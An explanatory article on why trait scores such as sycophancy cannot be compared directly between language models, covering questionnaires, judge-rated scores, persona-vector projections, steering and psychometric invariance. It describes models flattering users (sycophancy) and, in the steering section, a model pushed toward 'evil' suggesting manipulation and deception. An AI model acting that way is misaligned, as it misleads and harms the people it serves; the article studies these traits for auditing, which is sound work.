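# Comparing character across language models when trait directions are specific to each model

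## Two ways of scoring a model's character

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, differ in character as well as skill. One may praise a weak business plan that another would criticize. Researchers call such tendencies "traits" and have developed several ways to score them. Suppose an auditor receives two models, A and B, each with a score for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is true. The auditor wants to know which model is more sycophantic.

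Whether the character scores of two models, A and B, can be compared depends on where the scores come from. The older method uses text. Each model answers a personality questionnaire, or it writes freely and another model grades the result. Both A and B are then given the same items and scored on the same scale. The newer method uses a model's internal computation, the numbers it produces on the way to its text. This kind of score, called an internal readout, is a position along a line that researchers have found inside one particular model, and it is far from obvious what in model B would correspond to a line in model A.

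### Scores from a model's text

A personality questionnaire consists of short statements, called items, and a fixed rating scale. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of items, has some that come close to sycophancy, such as "Conform to others' opinions" and "Need the approval of others". A person taking the test rates each item on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". The IPIP score is the sum of these ratings, counted as 1 to 5, while many other tests use the average.

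Some items are scored in reverse. HEXACO, a questionnaire covering six broad domains of personality, has a Sincerity scale. Lee and Ashton's *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* describes people who score low on it as flattering others, or pretending to like them, to obtain favors. Low Sincerity is probably the closest thing to sycophancy in a standard test. UBC Sauder's *HEXACO Personality Inventory (HEXACO PI)* reproduces a sample item from the same domain, about acting very nicely toward a disliked person in order to get something. Agreeing suggests less honesty, so on a five-point scale the scorer changes a 5 to a 1 and a 4 to a 2.

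An early systematic attempt to put such tests to language models, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), covered 18 of them and found reliable and valid scores for some models under specific prompts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, spell out what is by now the conventional procedure. They put 137 items from five published instruments to each model, one item per request, with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation). The instruments had different answer formats, from true-or-false to a seven-point scale, so Liu and colleagues moved each answer x onto a common range, using the lowest and highest answers that the format allows:

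q = 100 × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Each answer is rescaled to a value q from 0 to 100, so a 4 becomes 75 on a five-point scale and 50 on a seven-point scale. Reverse-keyed items are scored as 100 − q. The questionnaire score for a trait is the mean over its items.

Researchers administer and score questionnaires in different ways. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) describes giving a HEXACO test on a six-point scale, which has no middle answer, and converting the scores to a five-point scale so that they can be compared with published human data. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares the probability the model assigns to the digits 4 and 5 with the probability it assigns to 1 and 2, so the model never has to choose a rating. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and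 colleagues (2025) reworded the items because a model may have seen the originals in its training data. They also left one of their five tests out of a consistency calculation because it alone used seven-point answers. When two questionnaires use different scales, anyone can at least see the mismatch on the forms and correct for it. Questionnaires have other problems when a language model fills them in. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) reports that forward- and reverse-keyed items can give the same model two different profiles.

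For a judge-rated score, the researcher instead gives the model open questions or situations, and a second language model, the judge, grades each free-form response against a description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with grades from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (trait strongly present). *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) averaged such grades over many inputs. It calculated each grade as the average of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each number.

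These scores depend entirely on the judge, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared their judge with two human raters. They used pairs of responses in which the judge had graded one below 20 and the other above 70. On sycophancy, one rater agreed with the judge on 27 of 30 pairs and the other on 28. These pairs are easy to tell apart, so the agreement doesn't show whether a person would notice any difference between a model that averages 55 and one that averages 48.

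### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which computes a second list of the same length and adds it to the first. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the list at a given layer for a given token.

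A list of d numbers also marks a point in a space of d dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map, so researchers speak of a model's activation space and of distances and directions in it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea that a direction can carry meaning to Word2vec, an early system that turned words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a list close to the one for "queen". Similarly, a trait direction is a line in one model's activation space along which a trait such as sycophancy varies. Many papers call it a persona vector.

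### Extracting a trait direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted their method from one that Runjin Chen and colleagues published in 2025. The method first gets the model to display the trait and then its opposite. For a finished chatbot, Lambert explains, a strong language model receives the trait's name and a short description and writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues were extracting directions from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they instead wrote pairs of descriptions of a character named Alex. For sycophancy, one description says that Alex drops any opinion the moment he senses disagreement, and the other says that he prides himself on intellectual honesty. The model then has to continue a sentence, such as one in which someone asks Alex whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant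 as the friend believes. They combined five phrasings with 20 situations to make 100 prompts per trait.

Many of the responses are unusable. A model with a sycophantic prompt may still write something candid, and a half-trained model may write nonsense. So the judge grades each response twice, once for whether it shows the intended character and once for coherence, and only responses that score above 50 on both are kept. The share that passes depends heavily on the form of the prompt. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a direction for "evil" (malicious intent toward people), 72% of response pairs passed with character descriptions like Alex's, compared with 28% with story prompts and 14% with dialogue prompts.

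For each surviving response the researchers record the activation at one chosen layer for every token the model generated, and average these into a single list. They then average over all the responses that show the trait, and separately over all those that show its opposite. The trait direction is the difference:

v = mean(+) − mean(−)

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two sets have in common, such as the English language, the 20 situations and Alex himself. It leaves whatever differs systematically between them. Ideally that is only the trait, but any other systematic difference goes into v as well. If the sycophantic responses are also more excitable, for example, v will include excitability. Because of this concern, Liu and colleagues built two directions from each set of scenarios, one from the tokens of the response and one from the tokens of a short rationale that gives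 the motive behind it. They think the response tokens carry too much information about format and subject matter.

For example, in two dimensions, if mean(+) is (5, 2) and mean(−) is (2, −2), then v is (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. A real v has thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

Researchers commonly choose a layer by extracting a direction at several layers and keeping the one with the strongest effect on behavior, as Lambert describes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fixed the layer at 16 or 20, depending on the model and the trait, because earlier work had found middle-to-late layers most effective.

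### Reading along a direction and steering with it

Once v exists, a researcher can take any activation h from the same model, at the same layer, and ask how far it lies along v. This is the projection:

p = (h · v) / ‖v‖

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing by ‖v‖, the length of v, makes the result independent of that length. With the numbers above, an activation of (4, 1) has a projection of (4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5, or 3.2. For comparison, the average sycophantic response projects to 4.6 and the average honest one to −0.4.

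Ma and colleagues use a related formula. They collect activations under a neutral prompt, average them, and calculate what fraction of the way the average lies from mean(−) toward mean(+). If the neutral average were (4, 1), the fraction would be 0.72. They then use that fraction to interpolate between the judge's average grades for the two sets, which gives a score from 0 to 100 that combines an internal readout with the judge's ratings.

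A projection also depends on which tokens supply the activation. Lambert describes readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, which predict how strongly the coming response will show the trait. Ma and colleagues average over the response itself. The sign is also a matter of convention. Liu and colleagues subtract the high end of each trait from the low end, so a larger projection along one of their directions means less of the high end. An auditor would need to know these details about each reading before comparing it with another.

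Steering uses the same v for a different purpose. While the model is generating text, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations,

h ← h + c × v

and watches what happens to the output. A positive c should strengthen the trait and a negative c should weaken it. Lambert gives a feel for the scale in a model steered toward "evil": at 0.5 the advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 the model suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Moskvoretskii and colleagues first shrink v to length 1 and then multiply it by the average length of the model's activations at that layer, so that a c of 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation.

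Reading returns a number without changing the model. Steering changes the model's behavior, and a judge usually has to grade the resulting text to produce a number. Successful steering, which papers often present as evidence that a direction is the right one, is good evidence that the direction causally affects the trait but weaker evidence that it measures the trait well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted "evil" from one model in three ways, using character descriptions, stories and dialogues. All three directions steered the model toward malice, yet the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Directions that far apart can give quite different readings of the same activation, and steering alone does not show which reading to trust. The choice of judge mattered much less. When they replaced GPT-4.1-mini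 with another judge model and repeated the extraction, the new direction for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one.

### Why a direction belongs to one model

Every number in v comes from the activations of the model under study. If model A represents each token with 4,096 numbers and model B with 3,584, the projection formula cannot be applied to an activation from B and a direction from A, because the two lists differ in length. Even if the lengths matched, the result would not be meaningful, because nothing in the models' separate training gives the seventeenth number in A's list the same role as the seventeenth in B's. Researchers therefore usually extract a direction for the same trait in each model separately. The resulting scores, say 3.2 for A and 5.1 for B, have no common unit or zero point.

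Some pairs of models are more alike than others, however. Moskvoretskii and colleagues worked with 17 checkpoints, or saved states, from the initial training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The earliest was saved after about 4 billion tokens of text and the last after about 6 trillion. They also used versions saved after the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant. All of these have the same layers and lists of the same length, and each was trained from the one before, so a direction from one at least fits into another.

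A model family is a looser grouping, made up of models from one developer that share architecture and training lineage, such as Qwen from Alibaba or Llama from Meta. Bhandari and colleagues chose several models from the same families because these have similar structures. But models in a family can vary greatly in size, and so may have activations of different lengths. Liu and colleagues, for instance, tested Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Models from different families may also differ in developer, training data and how they split text into tokens.

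Internal readouts also require access to the model's internals, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, and companies that offer a model only as an online service do not give outsiders that access. Questionnaires do not require it, so Bhandari and colleagues could give theirs to GPT-4. An auditor who does not have the weights of both A and B can compare them only by the text they produce.

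## Why raw projections from two models have no common unit or zero point

An auditor who extracts a sycophancy direction in each model, and reads 3.2 from A and 5.1 from B, faces three problems in comparing the readings. First, B's direction has to track sycophancy in B as A's does in A. Second, the units may differ, since a step of 1 along B's direction may be a much smaller change in sycophancy than a step of 1 along A's. Third, the zero points may differ, since a reading of 0 may correspond to different amounts of sycophancy in the two models. The usual practice of extracting a direction in each model separately addresses only the first problem.

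A model and an altered copy that produces exactly the same output have the same character, so any difference between their raw projections must come from the method.

### Rotating the activations

Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, allow such copies. Each layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the product back to the stream. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the output unchanged, a property they call computational invariance.

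The proof follows one activation x through the network. Let Q be a rotation and Qᵀ the opposite rotation, so that applying both does nothing. The copy starts with xQ where the original starts with x. In each layer, QᵀW replaces the first matrix W, which gives

(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

The nonlinear function therefore receives the same numbers as before. Multiplying the second matrix by Q on the right rotates the layer's result, so the layer adds a rotated result to a rotated stream. The same happens in every layer, and a final Qᵀ undoes the rotation just before the model calculates next-token probabilities.

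The argument must also account for the normalization step between the stream and each layer. RMSNorm, a common form, divides the activation by its length (up to a constant). Rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but the next matrix can absorb those factors, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. LayerNorm, a related form, also subtracts the average of the entries, and Ashkboos and colleagues moved that subtraction into the neighboring matrices before rotating.

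Engineers do this to real models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated Llama-2 70B so they could delete the coordinates that mattered least, and removed up to 25% of its parameters while keeping 99% of its performance on their test tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to run models on 4-bit numbers.

In two dimensions, an activation h = (3, 4) has a projection of 3 onto a trait direction v = (1, 0). Rotating the model's activation space by 90 degrees gives a copy in which h becomes (−4, 3). A researcher who extracts the trait direction again from the copy gets (0, 1), because the activations behind it have rotated too, and the projection is still 3. A researcher who reuses (1, 0) gets −4, which makes the copy look strongly candid even though it writes exactly the same text as the original.

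Smaller changes of this kind can go unnoticed. TransformerLens, a software library for studying models' internals, by default merges the learned factors of the last normalization step into the matrix that produces the output. This doesn't change the model's text, but researchers often multiply a direction by that matrix to see which words the direction favors. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) points out that the result then includes the normalization factors. When the same paper applied Gemma's final normalization to its emotion directions, "guilt" dropped out of the top five words for the guilt direction.

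### Rescaling them

The normalization step also leaves the overall scale free. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) gives the reason in one line, where RMS is the quantity that RMSNorm divides by:

RMS(αx) = α RMS(x)

If an activation grows tenfold, so does its divisor. Divided by their lengths, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). So suppose someone multiplies by 10 the matrix that produces the first activations and everything that each layer adds to the stream. Every activation becomes ten times longer, every layer still receives the same normalized input, and the output stays the same. (Real implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which needs adjusting too.)

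In the example, the rotated activation (−4, 3) becomes (−40, 30), and the direction, when extracted again, becomes (0, 10). The projection formula divides by the direction's length, so the reading is 30. An auditor would conclude that the copy is ten times as sycophantic as the original.

Rotations commute with RMSNorm, but *DOTResize* (2025) notes that invertible transformations in general do not. This limits the freedom to rescale, because one factor has to apply to the whole stream and the sycophancy direction can't be stretched on its own.

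Models differ enough in activation scale to affect comparisons in practice. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared three models at five layers and found that activations in GPT-J and Pythia were on average 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as in Llama. Activations also grew with depth, by a factor of 3.1 over the five layers in GPT-J and 8.8 in Llama, so the choice of layer alone can change a raw projection severalfold.

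Trait directions can also differ in length. When the average activations at the two ends of a trait are projected onto v, the distance between them is always exactly the length of v. If v had length 5 in one model and 35 in another, a difference of 5 between two projections would span the whole distance between the two ends in the first model, but only a seventh of it in the second.

Steering strengths aren't comparable across models either. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a strength of 2 in Llama had the same qualitative effects as a strength of 60 in Qwen. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), steering required strengths of 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in the stored vectors' lengths. However, its steering formula first divides each vector by its length, so larger activations in Gemma seem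 a likelier cause.

### Where zero falls

A projection of 0 means that the activation is at right angles to v, but the trait may still be present. The subtraction that produces v cancels whatever the two sets of responses share, but that shared part remains in the activations that a researcher later projects onto v.

In the earlier example, the sycophantic and honest averages, (5, 2) and (2, −2), projected to 4.6 and −0.4 along v = (3, 4). In a second model, every activation might also contain an extra (10, 0), perhaps because of the model's writing style. Its averages would then be (15, 2) and (12, −2). The direction would still be (3, 4) and the gap between the projections would still be 5, but the projections would be 10.6 and 5.6. The second model's honest average would therefore project higher than the first model's sycophantic average.

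Unlike the unit, the origin can't always be changed without affecting the model's output. In a network with LayerNorm, adding the same number to every entry of an activation has no effect, because the normalization subtracts it. RMSNorm doesn't do this subtraction, so a shift generally changes the output. Even then, there is no reason for the origin to be a neutral point for sycophancy. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) therefore measures from the average of examples that lack the behavior.

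Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, also needed a reference point. They used a direction that tracks how far a model is acting as its usual assistant character, and they wanted to stop models from drifting too far from that character. They set each model's limit at the 25th percentile of its own projections, which is roughly where its default responses lie, rather than at zero or at one number for all models.

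Even within one model, a cutoff that suits one set of texts may not suit another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained classifiers on the activations of four models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic requests in another, because the second collection scored lower overall. This is a problem for an auditor who averages activations over responses, because A and B will write different responses even to identical prompts, and some of the difference in their readings may come from the subject matter or style of the text.

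### Dividing by the length of the activation

The most common fix is to divide the projection by the length of the activation. This gives 3/5, or 0.6, for the original model and 30/50, also 0.6, for the copy with activations ten times as long. The result is the cosine of the angle between h and v, which rotation and rescaling don't change as long as v comes from the same model as h.

Dividing by length can also make readings more useful within one model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked how strongly harmful intent showed in the activations from layer to layer. Dividing by length raised the F1 score from 84.5 to 86.3 in Llama-8B and from 87.5 to 89.3 in OLMo2-7B. F1 is a measure of detection accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms.

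When the two models really are different, though, dividing by the activation's length makes the reading depend on everything else each model represents. Suppose B has the same two components as A, 3 and 4, plus an unrelated component of size 12. Its activation is (3, 4, 12), with a length of 13, so the reading falls from 3/5 to 3/13, or about 0.23, even though the component along the trait direction is still 3. Length also depends on where in the text the activation comes from. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found strong effects of position within the prompt, with the first token an outlier in Llama and Qwen models, and much more variation in Gemma than in either.

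The division also discards magnitude. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both give 0.6, even though the second lies twice as far along the trait direction. Magnitude matters even though the next layer normalizes its input, which leaves only the angle. The layer adds its result to the original, unnormalized activation, and a longer activation makes up a larger share of the sum.

For steering, the equivalent fix is to express the push as a fraction of the activation's length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this because lengths varied so much between checkpoints, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does the same to compare models of different sizes. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the fraction "carries the same meaning at every layer and in every model". That is true of the push's relative size, but only an experiment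 can show whether pushes of equal relative size change behavior equally. The match between Llama and Qwen in *Rule vs. Consequence* was qualitative.

### Standardizing each model on its own responses

Another option is to standardize each model's projections by subtracting the average projection of its default responses and dividing by the standard deviation of those default projections, a measure of how widely they spread. If A's default projections average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and B's average 30 with a standard deviation of 10, both sets will have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 after standardizing.

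The calculation sets every model's average to zero, which removes the difference between averages that the auditor wanted to measure. It therefore gives the same answer whether B is the rescaled copy of A or has the same unit and zero point as A but is far more sycophantic. That answer is right only in the first case. Ma and colleagues' interpolation between judged poles avoids this problem because the judge's grades come from outside the model.

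*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) standardizes each layer of each model when fitting a function that carries activations from one model to another. Whenever the result is used inside the second model, it restores the information lost in standardizing by multiplying by that model's standard deviation and adding its average back.

Standardized readings are still useful for following one model over time, such as when a conversation moves model A's reading two standard deviations above its usual level. Comparing that with a similar shift in model B is riskier, because each model's shift is divided by the standard deviation of its own readings on default responses. A raw shift of 1 is two standard deviations in a model with a standard deviation of 0.5, but half of one in a model with a standard deviation of 2.

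The unit can differ between traits even within one model. *Neural Transparency* (2025) projected system prompts onto several persona vectors and found substantially different scales, even after dividing by each vector's length. It rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 for display to users, which makes them easier to read but doesn't establish that 0.5 on one trait is as much as 0.5 on another.

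### Comparing the directions themselves

Calculating the cosine similarity between A's direction and B's, instead of comparing their readings, only makes sense if both directions use the same coordinates. In the worked example, the original model's direction was (1, 0) and the rotated copy's was (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, which normally suggests two unrelated traits, even though the models behave identically.

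Even when two models share coordinates, a comparison between them can depend on how the researcher scales those coordinates. Tsatsos compared the direction from safe to unsafe requests in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the corresponding direction in a model trained from it. Across eight overlapping subsets of the data, the raw cosine similarity ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 because a few coordinates with very large values dominated it. After dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the first model, Tsatsos got a stable average of 0.82.

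Cosines are also less informative in some models than in others. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) measured anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point the same way, in twelve models. It ranged from 0.491 in a version of Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. When nearly all activations point the same way, the cosines between them are nearly equal, and noise can hide the differences. Jeong first tried to correct for this by shifting and rescaling each model's table of cosines, but this doesn't change the correlations between models. Jeong therefore recommends reporting the anisotropy and treating values above about 0.95 as a warning.

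Even a cosine similarity of 1 between two models' sycophancy directions would not show which model is more sycophantic, because cosine similarity measures only the angle between the directions, not how far along them each model lies.

### Which statements survive

The psychologist S. S. Stevens worked out a way to sort such cases long before language models existed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how far one can change their numbers without spoiling their use:

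- On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any relabeling will do as long as different things keep different labels.
- On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, only the order counts, so any change that preserves the order is harmless.
- On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but zero is a convention. One may replace x with ax + b, where a is positive, which is how Celsius converts to Fahrenheit.
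- A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and one may only multiply by a positive constant.

Rescaling a model multiplies its projections by a constant, and moving its zero point adds a constant to them. Projections within one model are therefore at best an interval scale of sycophancy, and only if equal steps along the trait direction correspond to equal steps in sycophancy. If they don't, but more sycophancy always gives a higher projection, the scale is ordinal.

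| Statement | One model's readings multiplied by 10 | Constant added to one model's readings | One model's readings stretched unevenly, order kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, response 1 reads higher than response 2 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| In A, the gap between responses 1 and 2 is twice the gap between 3 and 4 | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| In A, response 1 reads twice as high as response 2 | Survives | Fails | Fails |
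| A certain prompt raises B's reading more than A's | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| B reads higher than A | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Rotation would leave every row intact, as long as the researcher extracts the direction again afterwards. The auditor's question, in the bottom row, concerns only order. Within a single model, order survives everything in the table. It may not survive between models, because Stevens's rules assume that all the numbers on a scale change together, and A's readings can change independently of B's. For example, suppose thermometers in two rooms show 20 and 50. If the first is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit, the first room is warmer, because 50°F is 10°C. The conversion for temperature is well known, but to compare A and B the auditor would have to find both a and b.

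Statisticians have long disagreed about how strictly to apply these categories. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that using them to forbid statistical methods does not work in practice, and that some data fit none of the four. Percentages, for instance, have a limit at both ends, as do projections divided by length, which always lie between −1 and 1.

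In a story by Frederic Lord, freshmen accuse a professor of selling them unusually low football numbers. The numbers are only labels, but a statistician averages them anyway, because the accusation is about the numbers themselves. An auditor may likewise average model A's raw projections and test whether they have risen since last month. The result may not answer the auditor's question about the models, however, because the rescaled copy shows that a projection can go from 3 to 30 while the model's behavior stays the same.

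## What must hold before trait scores can be compared between models

Questionnaire scores, like raw projections, may not be comparable between models. Even when models A and B rate the same statements on the same scale, a 4 from A may not mean the same as a 4 from B. Psychologists face this problem when they compare people from two countries, because respondents in one country may be more inclined to agree with any statement. A fair comparison requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group.

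### Structure, loadings and intercepts

Psychologists usually model the answer to one item as

x = τ + λη + ε

where x is the item score and η is the respondent's actual level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The intercept τ is the average score of respondents whose trait level is 0. The loading λ is the number of points by which the average score rises when the trait level rises by 1. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer.

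Suppose A and B are equally sycophantic, with η = 0.5, and the loading of an item is 0.8 in both. The intercept is 3.0 in A and 3.6 in B. Leaving out the error, their scores are

A: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4

B: 3.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.0

B looks 0.6 points more sycophantic. Adding more items with the same gap in intercepts would leave the average difference at 0.6 and make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

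Unequal loadings cause a different error, whose direction depends on the trait level. Suppose both intercepts are 3.0 but the loading is 0.8 in model A and 0.4 in model B. If both models have η = 0.5, A scores 3.4 and B scores 3.2. If both have η = −0.5, A scores 2.6 and B scores 2.8. A looks more sycophantic than B in the first case and less sycophantic in the second, although their trait levels are equal in both.

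Full invariance means that respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In practice researchers test for weaker forms in steps. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, gives the standard three:

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What a researcher may then compare |
|---|---|---|
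| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The structure of the test, but no scores |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average trait levels |

With metric invariance, an auditor could test whether a certain prompt raises sycophancy more in model B than in model A, but the auditor needs scalar invariance to determine which model is more sycophantic.

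To test the levels, a researcher fits the equation to both groups at once, first requiring only the same structure, then equal loadings, then equal intercepts as well. Each restriction tends to worsen the fit, and a level passes if the fit worsens only slightly. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and should conventionally be at least 0.95. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), which concerns surveys in many countries, allows the CFI to change by less than 0.02 at the metric step and less than 0.01 at the scalar step.

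*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran this sequence to compare men and women simulated by a language model. The CFI fell from 0.954 to 0.953 with equal loadings, and then to 0.932 with equal intercepts. Only the equal loadings meet the cutoffs above, so a difference between the two groups' average scores could come from the items.

The test can also miss a bias that shifts every answer equally. If every intercept is 0.6 higher in B and every loading is 0.8, B's answers look exactly like those of a model whose trait level is 0.75 higher, and no statistical test can distinguish the two. Reverse-keyed items help expose this bias. Before rescoring, such an item has a loading of −0.8, so an answer that is 0.6 too high implies a trait level 0.75 lower, which contradicts the other items.

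### Agreeing with opposite statements

Language models do contradict themselves in this way. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item test of the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online. After rescoring the reverse-keyed items, they subtracted each respondent's average on those items from their average on the forward-keyed ones. A respondent who strongly agreed with every item would score 5 − 1 = 4.

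People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. Only the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 results were statistically significant.

Those models are now old, but *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* found the same problem in 56 more recent ones, using a 300-item test and 20,993 people for comparison. For each respondent, the paper averaged the raw answers to the forward-keyed items and, separately, to the reverse-keyed items. Among people, the correlation between the two averages was between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait, as expected if people respond to the content of the items. Among models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81. Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

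The same two averages give both the bias and the trait level. On a five-point scale, a model that averages 4.0 on forward-keyed items and 3.6 on reverse-keyed ones has a bias of (4.0 + 3.6)/2 − 3, or 0.8. Its trait level is (4.0 − 3.6)/2, or 0.2, above the midpoint. Such bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. In the equation, it gives each model a different intercept, so scalar invariance fails.

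Bigger models were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice the median on openness and extraversion.

An auditor can cancel a uniform bias by using equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, because the bias raises half of the rescored answers and lowers the other half. But the average can then look normal even for a model that gives the same answer to every item, as five of the 56 models did. A model that always answers 4, for example, scores 4 on half the items and 2 on the rest, which averages to 3.

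Published comparisons often use raw averages anyway. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, scored three models on 16 traits and found that they differed most on introversion, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.6, GPT-4o 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.3. Reading these numbers as differences in introversion assumes that loadings and intercepts are equal across the models. Repeating the test doesn't check that assumption. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, five times in each of two languages, and found structured profiles specific to each model. But a model that consistently agrees too readily would also produce a stable, distinct profile.

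### Whether the items group in the same way

In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues tested whether the models' questionnaire answers had the same structure as people's. They gave the same three models the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, and had each model answer as 100 different personas, such as someone who loves to hike. In human data, the items form five fairly clean groups, one per trait. No model's answers formed these groups under any of the prompts.

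When the models answered each item in a fresh conversation, the five-trait structure had a CFI of 0.24 for GPT-3.5, 0.29 for Llama 2 and 0.53 for GPT-4. Human answers to the 50-item test gave a CFI of 0.71, also well below the usual standard of 0.95. Human data came close to that standard only after researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones and added a separate factor for the tendency to agree. When Sühr and colleagues tried this with the models' data, the calculation did not converge.

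Many papers report internal consistency as evidence that a test works, but it can be high even when a one-trait model fits the answers poorly. Llama 2 had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, where 0.7 usually counts as acceptable, on scales whose one-trait model had a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.49. Alpha rises when answers to different items vary together for any reason, even one unrelated to the trait being measured.

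Sühr and colleagues concluded that the BFI-2 is not invariant between people and the language models they tested. They could not compare the models with one another, because comparing loadings and intercepts makes sense only if the basic structure fits in each group.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that human populations often fail these tests too, and calls their use as a measure of a model's capability "trivial and irrelevant". This is a reasonable objection to using invariance to score how well a model imitates people, but it does not help someone who wants to compare two models. When two countries fail the test, researchers have no good basis for comparing their averages either. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, for example, tried fitting the structure within each country first and keeping only the countries where it fit.

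### The dispute over human questionnaires

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI systems instead of giving them human tests. They point out that if a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm read 0, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. Similarly, researchers have calibrated personality tests on people, and the calibration may not hold for anything else.

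One example is the item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a human sample, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). In GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%, and the item loaded almost as strongly on neuroticism (0.24).

This example is weaker than it looks because the GPT-4 "sample" was 100 runs of one model with some randomness in its word choice. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because the answers never varied. Loadings from such data describe how random variations in the answers correlate, which may have little to do with the model's lasting character. The researchers themselves call it disputable to treat a model as a population.

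Its more general argument applies to models A and B. Developers train models on different data, so invariance can fail between two models as well as between models and people. For example, MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law could raise a model's score without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, training a model to describe itself as candid could lower its questionnaire score for sycophancy without changing how it responds to a weak business plan.

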